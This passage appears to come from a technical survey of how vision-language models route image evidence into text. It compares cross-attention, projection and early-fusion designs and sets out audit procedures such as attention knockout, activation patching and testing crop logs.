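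A model can attend to the right place and still fail, either because the vectors there lack the detail or because the model doesn't use it. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) provides data that help to separate these causes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on four game-like tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful actions, and tested it with questions about the images, including how many holes were in a grid. Before training, the vectors usually contained the number of holes, but the model mostly failed to use it. The model answered 28.9% correctly, while a classifier could read the right number from the vectors in a middle layer 80.6% of the time.

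Low classifier scores are harder to interpret, because a classifier can fail to extract information that is present. On the encoder's output, the classifier never exceeded 69% for the same question. But the language model gets all its information about the picture from the encoder, so the encoder's output must contain at least what the classifier found in the middle layer. This also weakens the paper's conclusion that training left perception unchanged, which relies on the encoder's scores staying flat while those in the language model rose.

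The other half of the title is also stronger than the evidence. During training, the average attention to an image token rose from 0.340 to 0.358 of the average for all tokens. This ratio measures how much the model attends to the image, but not where. Zhang, Liao and colleagues then raised the attention to all image tokens in the untrained model's later layers. Accuracy rose from 28.9% to 33.9% on the holes question and by 1 to 3 points on the other three tasks. More attention to the image can evidently help a little, but the change favoured no particular patch, so it does not show whether the model found the right region.

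If an attention map highlights the green banana, the auditor can test that region by replacing its tokens, and a margin around them, in every copy of the image. If this harms the answer more than replacing an equally large area of the table, the model needed those tokens.

### Which tools work on a cross-attention model?

Several of these tools assume that image tokens pass through the language model's residual stream, which they don't in Llama 3.2-Vision.

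| Tool | Use on Llama 3.2-Vision |
|---|---|
| Logit lens and LatentLens | Not on the image vectors, which never enter the residual stream |
| Transcoder tracing | Only at text positions, unless researchers add links through the cross-attention layers |
| Replacing an object's tokens | Yes, on the vectors that the cross-attention layers read |
| Restoring vectors inside the encoder | Yes |
| Attention maps | Yes, from the cross-attention layers |

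An auditor could still apply a lens to the text positions to find the layer where the representation of "banana" begins to resemble "green", but this would not show which image patch the colour came from.

Replacing image tokens should be easier in a cross-attention model than in LLaVA, because one replacement covers every cross-attention layer, whatever the order of the prompt. Attention maps look less promising, since Llama's cross-attention tends to give more weight to the same few image tokens for every word. These are predictions from the architecture, because none of the experiments in this section used a cross-attention model.

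## Do findings on one design hold on another?

Suppose researchers block attention in LLaVA and find that the question's tokens collect a banana's colour in layer 10. An auditor of a different model might hope to reuse the method (attention knockout), the qualitative finding (the question's tokens collect the colour) or the exact location (layer 10). Any one of these can apply to that model even if the others don't.

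The methods mostly carry over from one design to another. Attention knockout and activation patching work on all three designs with small changes. Exact locations usually don't carry over. Palacios and colleagues found that the middle layers matter most in six projection models and one cross-attention model, but the layer where the effect peaks differs from model to model. It is harder to tell whether qualitative findings carry over, because few studies have used the same procedure on more than one design.

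### One procedure on three models

*FG-TRACER* compares two projection models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a cross-attention model, Llama 3.2-Vision 11B. The researchers had earlier traced four routes in Llama, and they blocked the same routes in all three models, nine layers at a time. The models answered questions about text in photographs (TextVQA), captioned photographs (COCO) and reasoned step by step about charts (ChartQA). The researchers kept about 2,000 correct answers per model and task, but only about 400 for LLaVA on charts.

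A one-word answer has a single probability to compare with and without the block, but a caption has one for each token. Let *p*₁ to *p*_L be the probabilities of the *L* tokens in the original answer, and let *p̂*₁ to *p̂*_L be the probabilities of the same tokens with a route blocked. Multiplying each set gives the probability of the whole answer, *p* or *p̂*. The researchers take the *L*-th root of both before comparing them:

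Δ = 100 · (*p̂*^(1/*L*) − *p*^(1/*L*)) / *p*^(1/*L*)

The root matters because the chart answers average 125 tokens. If a block lowers the probability of every token by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.84%, since 0.95¹²⁵ is about 0.0016. If a block lowers it by 10% per token, the answer's probability falls by more than 99.99%, so the two blocks would look almost the same on a graph. Taking the root gives falls of 5% and 10% instead.

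Averaging over tokens can also hide an important effect. Suppose that blocking the image cuts the probability of "green" from 0.9 to 0.009 and leaves every other token unchanged. Δ is then −21% in a 20-token caption but only −4% in a 125-token answer, even though the colour depends almost entirely on the blocked route.

The main differences between the models were:

| | LLaVA-1.5 | Llama 3.2-Vision | Qwen2.5-VL |
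|---|---|---|---|
| Where image content starts to enter the text | earliest layers | first cross-attention layers | middle layers |
| Number of stages | two | one | one |
| Effect of blocking the last position from itself | negligible | negligible | strong in the earliest layers |
| Captions: direct reading of the image by the last position | declines in the last layers | continues | continues |
| Final answer after written reasoning: image content still entering the text | a little | almost none | almost none |

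Llama is not the odd one out in any of the five rows. If the design determined these results, we would expect the two projection models, Qwen and LLaVA, to resemble each other and differ from Llama. Instead, Qwen differs from the other two in how late image content enters the text, and LLaVA differs in the number of stages. This doesn't prove that the design is irrelevant, because if every two-to-one split were random and independent, there would still be about a 13% chance that Llama was never the odd one out.

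Some results held for all three models. Blocking the last position's access to the text mattered in the early layers and again after most of the image content had entered the text. After that point, the last position also took information directly from the image for captions and for writing in photographs.

The nine-layer window weakens the comparison because it blocks a different share of the routes in each model. It covers 9 of LLaVA's 40 layers and 9 of Qwen's 28, but only one or two of Llama's eight cross-attention layers. It could also make two stages look like one. If image content entered Llama separately in layers 3 and 8, windows centred on layers 4 to 7 would block both, and the graph would probably show a single large drop. The supplement to *FG-TRACER* reports similar overall patterns in Llama for windows of 3 to 15 layers. However, a three-layer window often contains no cross-attention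 layer, so its graph must return to zero between cross-attention layers whether or not there are separate stages.

The supplement also repeats the TextVQA experiment on wrong answers, and the patterns match those for right answers in all three models, so an auditor can't use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that a breakdown in combining image and text doesn't explain the errors. That goes too far, because a route can carry the wrong content and still have the same average influence.

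### Final answers after written reasoning

The researchers ran two tests on the chart questions. The first covered the whole chain of reasoning, while in the second they gave the model its completed reasoning and measured only the short final answer. Blocking the text from attending to the image mattered much less in the second test than in the first for all three models, and hardly at all for Llama and Qwen. The final answers evidently draw mainly on the written reasoning.

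This is unsurprising given Llama's sample answers. Asked for the value of the largest yellow bar, the model writes that the bar "corresponds to 'Freedom Republicans' with a value of 72", so it only has to copy the number to give its final answer of 72. In another example, it estimates from the height of a bar that Colombia had about 175 deaths per 100,000 people, then repeats the estimate.

So an auditor who tests only the final answer may wrongly conclude that the model ignored the chart. The auditor has to test the step where the number first appears, or replace the chart and have the model write its reasoning again.

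LLaVA's remaining use of the image may come from weaker reasoning, as the researchers suggest. It also answered fewer questions correctly, and these may be a different mix, so comparing the three models only on questions they all answered correctly would be fairer.

### Which words depend on the image?

*FG-TRACER* also measures the effect of blocking the text from the image on individual words. It includes only each model's most frequent words, those above the 90th percentile. The table shows the largest and smallest falls in probability, two of each:

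| Model | Task | Largest falls | Smallest falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Charts | "first" 66%, "corresponding" 62% | "need" 2%, "a" 3% |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | Charts | "examine" 77%, "look" 70% | "need" 3%, "of" 3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Charts | "examine" 62%, "following" 39% | "the" 3%, "of" 4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Captions | "that" 82%, "another" 70% | "food" 1%, "of" 2% |
| Llama 3.2-Vision | Captions | "showcasing" 79%, "setting" 79% | "image" 0.3%, "of" 4% |
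| Qwen2.5-VL | Captions | "while" 66%, "setting" 65% | "image" 0.6%, "by" 3% |

The researchers conclude that words for relations, context and steps in a procedure are strongly grounded in the image, while articles, pronouns and prepositions come from patterns the language model learned from text. The claim about articles, pronouns and prepositions is convincing and holds across both designs. Most of the words with small falls are easy to predict from the text before them. Even "food" fits, because LLaVA often writes it after "a plate of" or "a bowl of".

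The first half is doubtful. The word "examine" doesn't describe anything in a chart. Without access to the image, a model might start its reply differently, perhaps by saying that it can't see a chart, and "examine" would become less likely whatever the chart showed. Replacing the chart with a different one would test this. If "examine" stays just as likely, its likelihood depends on the presence of a chart but not on what the chart shows.

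The frequency limit probably also excludes many of the words an auditor cares about most, such as the names of particular colours and objects, so these results don't show how strongly "green" depends on a picture of a banana.

### Do attention heads do the same job in both designs?

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) reports a sharper difference between designs. It uses a method called NOTICE to compare individual attention heads in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B. BLIP is a small cross-attention model from 2022, but its successor, BLIP-2, is a projection model.

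Earlier patching work on BLIP added random noise to the image's vectors, which produces inputs unlike those in training. Golovanevsky and colleagues instead paired photographs that differ mainly in one property, such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. Other pairs differed in the state of an object or the expression on a face. The model had to choose between two answers, such as whether a person looked happy or angry. The researchers patched one component's output at a time from the run on the right photograph into the run on the wrong one.

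The choice of corruption changed the result. With noise, patching BLIP's feed-forward components showed only the last layers to be important, but with paired photographs the middle layers also mattered. Pairs made with an image-editing model gave much the same pattern as pairs from the dataset, so an auditor doesn't need an existing collection of pairs.

Three of BLIP's cross-attention heads stood out on all three sets of photographs. The researchers worked out their functions by looking at their attention maps:

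- A head in layer 3 performs object detection. It attends from a word to the patches that show the corresponding object, or from a word such as "anger" to the mouth.
- A head in layer 5 performs object suppression, attending away from the named object.
- A head in layer 0 performs outlier suppression. A few uninformative patches attract very high attention in most heads, and this head spreads its attention over the others. The head in layer 5 also does this for faces.

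In LLaVA, the heads that mattered for changes to both the image and the text did nothing but suppress outliers. Golovanevsky and colleagues conclude that BLIP's cross-attention heads ground words in the image and that LLaVA's self-attention heads do not.

But they tested the two models at different positions. In BLIP, they patched heads at the correct answer word in the question. In LLaVA, patching there had almost no effect, changing the difference between the two answers' scores by at most 0.016 on average, so they instead patched the marker that opens the model's reply, where some heads changed the difference by up to 0.4. For many questions, the image evidence reaches that part of the prompt through earlier text tokens, so a head there may not need to attend to the object. The different head functions could come from the choice of position as much as from the design.

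In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) did find heads that locate objects in the same LLaVA model. They looked for heads that give much of their attention to the image and concentrate it in one compact area. They then combined the attention maps of the best three heads and drew a box around the highlighted area. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this method correctly located 86.5% of the described objects on a standard test, close to the 87.0% of Shikra-7B, a model trained for such tasks. The method worked in all ten projection models they tested.

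The two leading heads that Kang and colleagues identified in LLaVA-1.5-7B don't appear in NOTICE's list of important heads. A head can evidently attend to the right object without having much effect on the answer at the position NOTICE tested. Kang and colleagues didn't block the heads they identified, so their results can't show that LLaVA needs them to answer questions.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran that kind of test on eleven newer models in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*. They ranked heads by how much attention each gives to the correct region while the model writes the coordinates of a box. Blocking the top 20 heads, about 2% of the total, lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, whereas blocking 20 random heads had little effect. With the top heads blocked, the models still wrote properly formatted boxes, but in the wrong places. The same heads also mattered for questions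 about attributes, counting and spatial relations.

Scoring the heads by attention from the prompt instead picked out less important ones. This supports the suspicion about NOTICE, since researchers can miss the relevant heads by looking at the wrong position. Self-attention heads can help a model find an object in an image, even if NOTICE's test of LLaVA didn't show it. But none of the eleven models uses LLaVA-1.5's language model, so the test still needs to be repeated on that one.

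In one case, the exact locations of heads also carried over. Park and colleagues found heads in one model, then blocked the same heads in another model with the same language model but a different image encoder, connector and instruction training. Accuracy still fell sharply. The location of these heads seems to depend more on the language model than on the parts that supply the image.

*Unveiling Visual Perception in Language Models* (2024) reports that the heads attending to image tokens are concentrated in certain layers, but that their location and behaviour vary with the model and its training. An auditor can start with the heads found in a related model, but should repeat the blocking test on the model under audit.

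### Does a circuit found on text also serve images?

Findings may not carry over even within one model. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) gave three projection models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B) five tasks, each in two forms. In the counting task, for instance, the model counted bananas either in a picture or in a written list of objects.

For each form, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of attention heads and feed-forward units that accounts for most of the model's preference for the right answer. They ranked the components by their estimated effect on the answer, then replaced the outputs of the low-ranking ones with outputs from a prompt that had a different answer. They kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the preference. On average, the text circuits contained 7% of the components and the image circuits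 15%.

The circuits for counting objects in a picture and words in a list shared only about 18% of their components, after correcting for chance. The overlap was close to zero at the positions holding the picture or list, 12% at the question's positions, and 38% at the last position. A monitor that tracks the components used for counting words could therefore miss most of those used for counting objects.

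The circuits were more alike in function than in their components. Nikankin and colleagues swapped the parts of the text and image circuits that process the question, and the circuits still worked about as well as before. Swapping the parts that produce the answer had the same result. But swapping the parts that process the list and the picture worked no better than using random components. So a qualitative description of how the model handles a question can apply to both text and images even when the list of components doesn't.

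Some of the low overlap may reflect redundancy. If two groups of heads can do the same job, a small difference in ranking can put one group in the text circuit and the other in the image circuit. The result still held across different training schedules, appearing both in Gemma 3, whose language model saw images from the start of its training, and in Qwen2-VL, whose language model began as a text-only model.

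The researchers then tried to make the image tokens more useful by copying their vectors from later layers back into earlier ones. This raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average, or about a third of the gap between images and text. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they tried many pairs of layers and reported the best. The technique helped all three models, but each needed its own choice of layers. For counting, copying worked best from layer 20 to layer 15 in Qwen2-VL, from 28 to 23 in Pixtral, and from 36 to 5 in Gemma 3.

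### What else differs between the models?

No study discussed so far compares two designs while holding everything else constant. BLIP and LLaVA differ greatly in size, and also in their image encoders, language models and training data. The three models in *FG-TRACER* are closer in size but differ in the same other ways. When two of these models behave differently, the way the image joins the text is only one possible cause.

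Differences between models of the same design help to judge how much this matters. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* applies the same tests to three projection models. In one, the question's tokens couldn't attend to the image in any layer, but the last position could. The models had to name a coloured shape:

| Model | Intact | Question's tokens blocked from the image | No image |
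|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 100% | 100% | 24.5% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 26.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100% | 24.5% | 24.5% |

The same knockout had no effect on two of the models and reduced the third to its no-image score. Cross-attention can't explain this difference, because LLaVA is not a cross-attention model. Activation patching showed broadly similar routes in all three models. The main exception was questions about where a single shape was in a synthetic picture, for which only LLaVA relied on the question's tokens. Whether a finding holds in another model can therefore depend on the method that produced it.

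Model size made less difference within one family, Qwen3-VL. When text tokens and image tokens conflicted about how two objects in a natural image were arranged, the 4-billion-parameter version followed the text tokens in 91% of cases, and the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions did so in 99%. All three versions almost always followed the image tokens when naming an object.

Some findings hold across designs because they concern the image encoder, which comes before the join. Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, tested Llama 3.2-Vision 11B, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-14B on simple scatter plots. Inside each encoder, they replaced the tokens covering a data point with those from another plot. In the first layer, the answer always followed the replacement, as expected, since this amounts to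 editing that part of the picture. In later layers, replacing those tokens had less effect relative to replacing the whole layer, so the evidence had spread to other tokens. This happened in all three models, although each has a different encoder.

The same study found that the encoder's vectors could contain a point's correct coordinates even when the model's answer was wrong. Tartaglini and colleagues attribute these errors to the step where information passes from the encoder to the language model, and they suspect a basic limit of current architectures. If so, the limit isn't specific to one way of joining images, because all three models, whether they used cross-attention or projection, always counted a single point correctly and always failed with 16.

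### The main findings by design

In the table, "found" means at least one study observed the effect in a model of that design, and "untested" means none of the studies discussed so far ran a suitable test.

| Finding | Cross-attention | Projection | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layers contribute most of the image's effect | found | found | untested |
| The question's tokens pass image evidence to the answer | found, by knockout | found, for some tasks | untested separately from other prompt tokens |
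| The end-of-image token is a bottleneck | untested | not found | found, though not for Emu3 on VQAv2 |
| A final answer after written reasoning draws mainly on that text | found | found | untested |
| Right and wrong answers show the same flow patterns | found | found | untested |
| Some heads pick out the named object | found, in BLIP | found, though not by NOTICE | untested |
| Text and image versions of a task use mostly different components | untested | found | untested |
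| Evidence about an object spreads to other tokens in the encoder | found | found | untested |
| Some image tokens attract high attention but hold little evidence | found, by inspection | found, by inspection | found |

The only clear contrast between designs in this table is the end-of-image bottleneck, and the models in that comparison also differ in their training and image codes. No row shows an effect that is present in cross-attention models and absent from projection models, or the reverse, but so few cross-attention models have been tested that this could easily change. Most rows are still empty for early-fusion models, so an auditor would have to run those tests themselves.

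## Is one design easier to verify, and what does it cost?

Cross-attention is the easiest of the three designs to disconnect from the image, especially if a model has few cross-attention layers and its language model stayed frozen. But once visual evidence has entered the text, it is about as hard to trace as in the other designs.

| Criterion | Cross-attention | Projection | Early fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
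| Does the model work normally without the image route? | Yes, if the language model stayed frozen | Yes, if the language model stayed frozen, which is less common | Unclear, since no text-only original exists |
| Where can evidence enter the text? | Only in the cross-attention layers (8 of 40 in the smaller Llama 3.2-Vision) | In every layer | In every layer |
| Is a test at one place informative? | It can confirm one entry layer but not rule out the others | Sometimes, depending on the task and model | Yes for Chameleon's end-of-image token, less so for Emu3's |
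| Does the result survive further training? | The cut set does, but the text-only baseline may not | The cut set does, but the usual route may not | The cut set does, but the bottleneck may not |

The first criterion depends more on training than on how images are joined to the language model. Closing all of Flamingo's gates restores the original language model. Deleting the image tokens from a projection model does the same if training left its language model unchanged.

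How an auditor removes the input also affects the result. In *The Gate Always Closes*, Farazi, Ramasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 extra tokens describing how the objects in a picture relate to one another. Setting these tokens to zero instead of deleting them lowered scores on questions about relations by 2 to 5 points. In one version, the learned gate on the extra tokens ended at 0.005, nearly closed, but setting it to exactly zero raised accuracy by 6.7 points. These gates controlled an added signal, not the main image input, but an auditor of Flamingo should likewise set the gates to exactly zero and not assume that a small value has no effect.

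A test can reveal more about one model than about another of the same design. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that disabling five neurons in LLaVA lowered its accuracy at identifying objects by 8.3 points. PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL lost at most 1 point when the researchers destroyed about half of the vector at the most important layer. The paper calls the latter two models "early-fusion", but all three are projection models.

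Further training can also make an auditor's map out of date. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) tracked circuits in two text-only models during fine-tuning and found that they moved, with the attention parts much less stable than the feed-forward parts. This is a problem for an audit of image routes, which run through attention. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuning a small Qwen model on edited images raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. Copying only the fine-tuned middle layers into the original model raised accuracy to 24.3%, so much of the change lay elsewhere, mostly in later layers. A cut set is safer, because training cannot send information through a connection that the auditor has blocked.

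The strongest argument for cross-attention is that a developer can give an outside auditor one switch that blocks image input at every layer where it enters. A mask can do the same in a projection model, but it is easier to get wrong. The main weakness of cross-attention is that few current models use it.

Projection models are the most widely used and most studied. Their image tokens pass through the residual stream, where an auditor can inspect them with tools such as the logit lens. Their weakness is that visual evidence takes different routes for different tasks, and *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* found that it can switch routes when a researcher blocks one.

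Early fusion would be the easiest design to monitor if every early-fusion model had Chameleon's bottleneck, since one position would hold most of the visual evidence. But the bottleneck is learned, and a short round of fine-tuning can make it unnecessary.

### The price of cross-attention

Böhle and colleagues, at the research lab Kyutai, trained both kinds of model from the same text-only language model, Helium1-2B, on the same data. They list five differences between cross-attention and token insertion, their name for the projection design:

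| Cross-attention | Token insertion | Likely consequence for an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Has its own parameters for reading the image | Uses the language model's parameters | Cross-attention can be switched off without changing how text is processed |
| Attends to the image separately | Attends to image and text in one sum, with shared position numbering | Blocking the image in cross-attention doesn't rescale attention to text |
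| Adds attention layers | Uses the existing ones | The developer can choose how many entry layers to add |
| Leaves the image vectors unchanged | Updates them in every layer | There is no need to follow changes in the image vectors |
| Lets text attend only to the latest image | Lets text attend to all earlier images | Earlier images can reach the answer only through the text |

The last column is an inference from the models' architecture. Böhle and colleagues measured performance and efficiency but didn't test whether any of their models was easier to audit.

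Their results show what the different versions cost:

| Model | Documents and charts | Text in photographs | General questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, up to 1,156 image tokens | 74.2 | 74.5 | 60.6 | 69.8 |
| Cross-attention beside every self-attention layer | 70.8 | 73.1 | 60.4 | 68.1 |
| Cross-attention replaces every second self-attention layer | 68.4 | 72.0 | 58.8 | 66.4 |
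| Cross-attention replaces every fourth self-attention layer | 67.8 | 71.1 | 57.0 | 65.3 |
| Insertion, 128 image tokens | 62.7 | 70.8 | 57.8 | 63.8 |
| Insertion, 32 image tokens | 56.0 | 67.0 | 56.9 | 59.9 |

The best cross-attention version scores 68.1 on average, only 1.7 points below insertion, with most of the gap on documents and charts. But it has cross-attention in every block, so the image can enter at as many depths as in the insertion model. Only the two sparser versions have fewer entry layers, and they score 3.4 and 4.5 points below insertion.

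Those two versions also give up some of the text's self-attention, so part of their loss may come from that rather than from the number of entry layers. Closing their cross-attention layers would leave gaps in the language model where self-attention used to be. In all the Helium models, the language model was trained along with the new layers, so none of them keeps an unchanged text-only baseline. An auditor would probably want a frozen language model that keeps all of its self-attention and adds a few cross-attention layers, but this comparison doesn't include one.

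Compressing the image to 128 or 32 tokens reduces performance more than any of the cross-attention versions does, and it makes auditing less easy than they do. An auditor has fewer image tokens to mask, but text can still attend to them in every layer.

A smaller experiment suggests that passing the image vectors through the language model's feed-forward layers could recover some of the loss. This raised the average from 54.7 to 56.0. It shouldn't give image information a new route into the text, because those layers process each position separately, but it increased training memory by about three-quarters.

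Developers may prefer cross-attention for reasons unrelated to auditing. In a simulated live video, the version with cross-attention in every block processed 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for insertion, and used about a fifth as much memory.

### Fewer entry layers, or fixed image vectors?

*VISion On Request* (Bulat, Baldrati and colleagues, 2026) helps separate these two possible sources of the loss. It modifies a 0.5-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision model so that most layers process only text. In a few layers, text tokens attend to the image through cross-attention and to each other through self-attention. In a few others, ordinary self-attention covers both text and image and also updates the image vectors.

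| Cross-attention layers | Layers that update the image | Easier tests | Harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 63.3 | 51.8 |
| 8 | 0 | 63.4 | 52.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 63.5 | 52.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 63.2 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 4 | 63.3 | 56.9 |
| 8 | 7 | 63.9 | 58.3 |

The harder tests cover documents, charts, infographics and text reading. Increasing the cross-attention layers from six to ten made almost no difference, while adding seven layers that update the image gained 6.3 points on the harder tests. Those seven layers also add entry points, but the first three rows suggest that the updating matters more. So a design with few entry layers may lose few points on everyday photographs, but more on documents.

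In the final version of this model, a small router decides for each question how many of the updating layers to run. An auditor could log these decisions to see where image information could have entered, but not whether the answer used it. The router reads a token placed after the question, which may already contain information about the image, so it can choose a different number of layers for two photographs even for the same question. An auditor comparing two photographs should therefore run the same layers for both.

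### Converting an existing model

A developer can convert an existing projection model to cross-attention instead of training a new model from scratch. Böhle and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-VL-3B by training only the new layers and the last four blocks of the image encoder. Across nine benchmarks, the converted model's scores were on average 6.8% lower than the original's. On InfographicVQA, which asks about large graphics full of text, the score fell from 75.1 to 57.4. The average loss on the other eight benchmarks was 4.7%.

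Cross-attention itself probably doesn't cause most of the drop on InfographicVQA. When both Helium models started from the same language model, they differed by only 3.5 points on that benchmark (55.3 for insertion and 51.8 for cross-attention). The converted model, by contrast, had to learn cross-attention in 25,000 training steps, with a frozen language model that had been trained on inserted image tokens.

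Freezing the language model helps an auditor. Turning off the new layers leaves exactly the language model of Qwen2.5-VL, running without an image, so comparing the model with and without those layers shows what they contribute. This baseline isn't text-only like Llama 3.1, because Qwen2.5-VL's language model had already been trained on images.

In the video version, visual information can again travel through the text, because the marker tokens after each frame carry forward information about earlier frames. If a green banana appears early in a video and the question comes at the end, closing cross-attention only while the model reads the question won't remove the banana, because its colour may already be in the markers. The auditor has to close cross-attention from the first frame onwards, or block every later position from attending to the markers.

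These markers seem to hold a good deal of information. Letting the text attend to all 180 frames instead of only the latest raised scores by just 1.0 to 4.3 points, although some of the questions may not need the video at all.

The markers also give the auditor a convenient place to test. When the prompt contains only the frames, their markers and a final question, earlier frames can affect the answer only through the markers. The design imposes this restriction, whereas Chameleon learned to rely on its end-of-image token. In live captioning, however, the captions already written can also carry information forward.

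### Can training make the attention map trustworthy?

Another approach keeps the projection design but trains the model to attend to the right patches. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2025), in *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens*, add a penalty to ordinary training:

penalty = average over layers of KL(*P* ‖ *Q*)

*P* is the desired map. For example, if the task is to count how many times two lines cross, *P* is concentrated on the patches that contain the crossings. *Q* is the actual map, which shows how the last token of the answer divides its attention among the image tokens.

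Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted the crossings correctly in 62.6% of pictures with ordinary fine-tuning and in 70.2% with the penalty. Its accuracy at pointing to objects in photographs rose from 26.3% to 35.8%, and the maps became much sharper.

However, a sharper map doesn't show that the answer depends on the highlighted patches. The penalty scales *Q* to add up to 1 over the image, so it controls how the model divides its attention among patches but not how much attention goes to the image as a whole. In the original Qwen2.5-VL, only 2.3% of the last answer token's attention went to the image on average. A model could match *P* perfectly while taking almost no information from the image at that position.

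A bigger problem is that *Q*, as Esmaeilkhani and Latecki describe the method, appears to come from the attention matrix's row for the answer's last token. The model has already chosen that token before it computes that row, so attention there can't have influenced the choice. The training may still improve earlier positions, which use the same parameters, but the supervised map would not show how the model reached its answer.

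No experiment in the paper blocks the supervised attention. A test could block the text from attending to the crossings and, separately, to the same number of other patches, in both fine-tuned models. If blocking the crossings lowers accuracy more in the model trained with the penalty, the training has made its answers depend more on those patches. The accuracy gains suggest better use of the image, but without such a test we can't tell whether that use has become easier to check.

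The same researchers have since turned away from attention maps. In *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) call attention "an indirect and often unstable explanation". They instead train the image tokens so that a token covering a cat points in the direction that stands for "cat" in the model's vocabulary. This gives good outlines of objects, but it compares the vectors after the last layer, when text positions can no longer attend to them. The paper notes that the vectors play no part in predicting the next token at that stage. The map can therefore show that the model has information about the cat, but not that it used that information.

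Results from medical models show why heatmaps need a separate test. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether heatmaps overlapped the right region more than control regions, whether they matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one test, while ordinary chest X-ray classifiers passed all three.

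### Making the evidence pass through text

Some systems restrict access to the image more tightly than cross-attention does. *Unbiased Visual Reasoning with Controlled Visual Inputs* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a text-only model receives the question and can learn about the image only by sending short queries to a separate vision model. The vision model sees the image and the current query, but not the original question. It answers simple queries such as "Is the mug red?" and refuses those that call for judgement.

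The written replies are then the only route from the image to the answer. An auditor can read them, change "green" to "yellow" in one of them and run the rest again, without access to any weights. It matters much less which of the three designs the vision model uses, but its replies still need checking. Human reviewers attributed 56 of 100 wrong answers to the vision model.

The restriction can even help. The table compares the trained system with the best result from the same vision model answering on its own:

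| Vision model | Test | On its own | With restricted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SpuriVerse (misleading cues) | 47.4 | 53.8 |
| | MMVP (hard visual details) | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| | SeedBench (everyday scenes) | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3.2-Vision 11B | SpuriVerse | 40.2 | 46.5 |
| | MMVP | 48.0 | 52.7 |
| | SeedBench | 74.8 | 75.2 |

Ye and colleagues deliberately left out charts and tables, which are hard to break down into short queries. The design's disadvantage could be much larger on these images.

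*Perception or Reasoning?* (2026) tests a simpler version. Four models described each image before receiving the question, then answered from the description alone. Each model's average score fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points. Some questions may have been answerable without the image or the description, so scores with neither would help to interpret the result.

*See First, Answer Later* (2026) trains a model to write down the relevant evidence before answering. The evidence should be enough to determine the answer and should change when the image changes in a way that matters. This makes the text a useful record, but if the answering step can still attend to the image tokens, the auditor has to block that attention before treating the text as the only source.

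### A log of crops is not enough

Some models can zoom in on parts of an image while they reason, which leaves a log of the regions they requested. *CodeV* (2025) calls a correct answer faithful if at least one of the crops contains the relevant object. This test shows that the model requested the right region, but not that it used the crop to answer.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, tested this by replacing the first crop. They checked whether the model's next remark correctly said if the target was there:

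| Model | Claims to see an absent target | Denies seeing a visible target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| PixelReasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |
| FaithTwI | 2.2% | 8.7% |

The first three models zoomed in when answering more than 94% of questions, but zooming raised their accuracy by at most 3 points and sometimes lowered it. Zhao and colleagues suspect that these models' training included too many questions answerable without zooming. They trained their own model, FaithTwI, on questions where the right crop improved the answer.

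The log is more meaningful when the details are too small to see without cropping. In *VisualNeedle* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 31.2% with the crops it requested and 8.3% when black images replaced them. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 56.0% to 12.0%. Both models are closed, but a tester who runs the cropping tool can replace its output without access to the model's internals.

### A test procedure for each design

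An auditor who can only prompt the model follows the same procedure for every design. The auditor collects pairs of images that call for different answers to the same question, runs each one several times, and includes an irrelevant edit as a control. *See, Think, Use* (2026) uses such pairs in a similar protocol and also varies the number of image tokens and the amount of reasoning. If adding image tokens corrects an answer, the model had probably missed the detail. The questions for the next stage are those where the answer changes to match the image.

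For a cross-attention model:

1. If the developer provides a switch, close every cross-attention layer from the first image to the last word of the answer. Swap the photograph while they are closed, and check that the answer's probabilities stay the same.
2. With the weights, compare the language model with its text-only original. If they match, use the original as the baseline.
3. With access to the internal computation, give different photographs to different groups of cross-attention layers and see which group the answer follows. Then patch the text positions, including any markers after earlier images.

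For a projection model:

1. If the developer can apply a mask, block every later position from the image tokens in every layer, and swap the photograph to check the mask.
2. With access to the internal vectors, combine the text vectors from one image with the image tokens of another. Include the formatting tokens, and see which source the answer follows.
3. Block each route alone and then both together. In a longer answer, do this at the word where the fact first appears.

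For an early-fusion model:

1. Apply the same mask and check it in the same way.
2. With access to the internal vectors, patch the end-of-image token between two photographs that differ only in the relevant detail. Then patch the image positions and the remaining text positions separately.
3. If the end-of-image token carries most of the effect, monitor it, and repeat the patching after every round of training.
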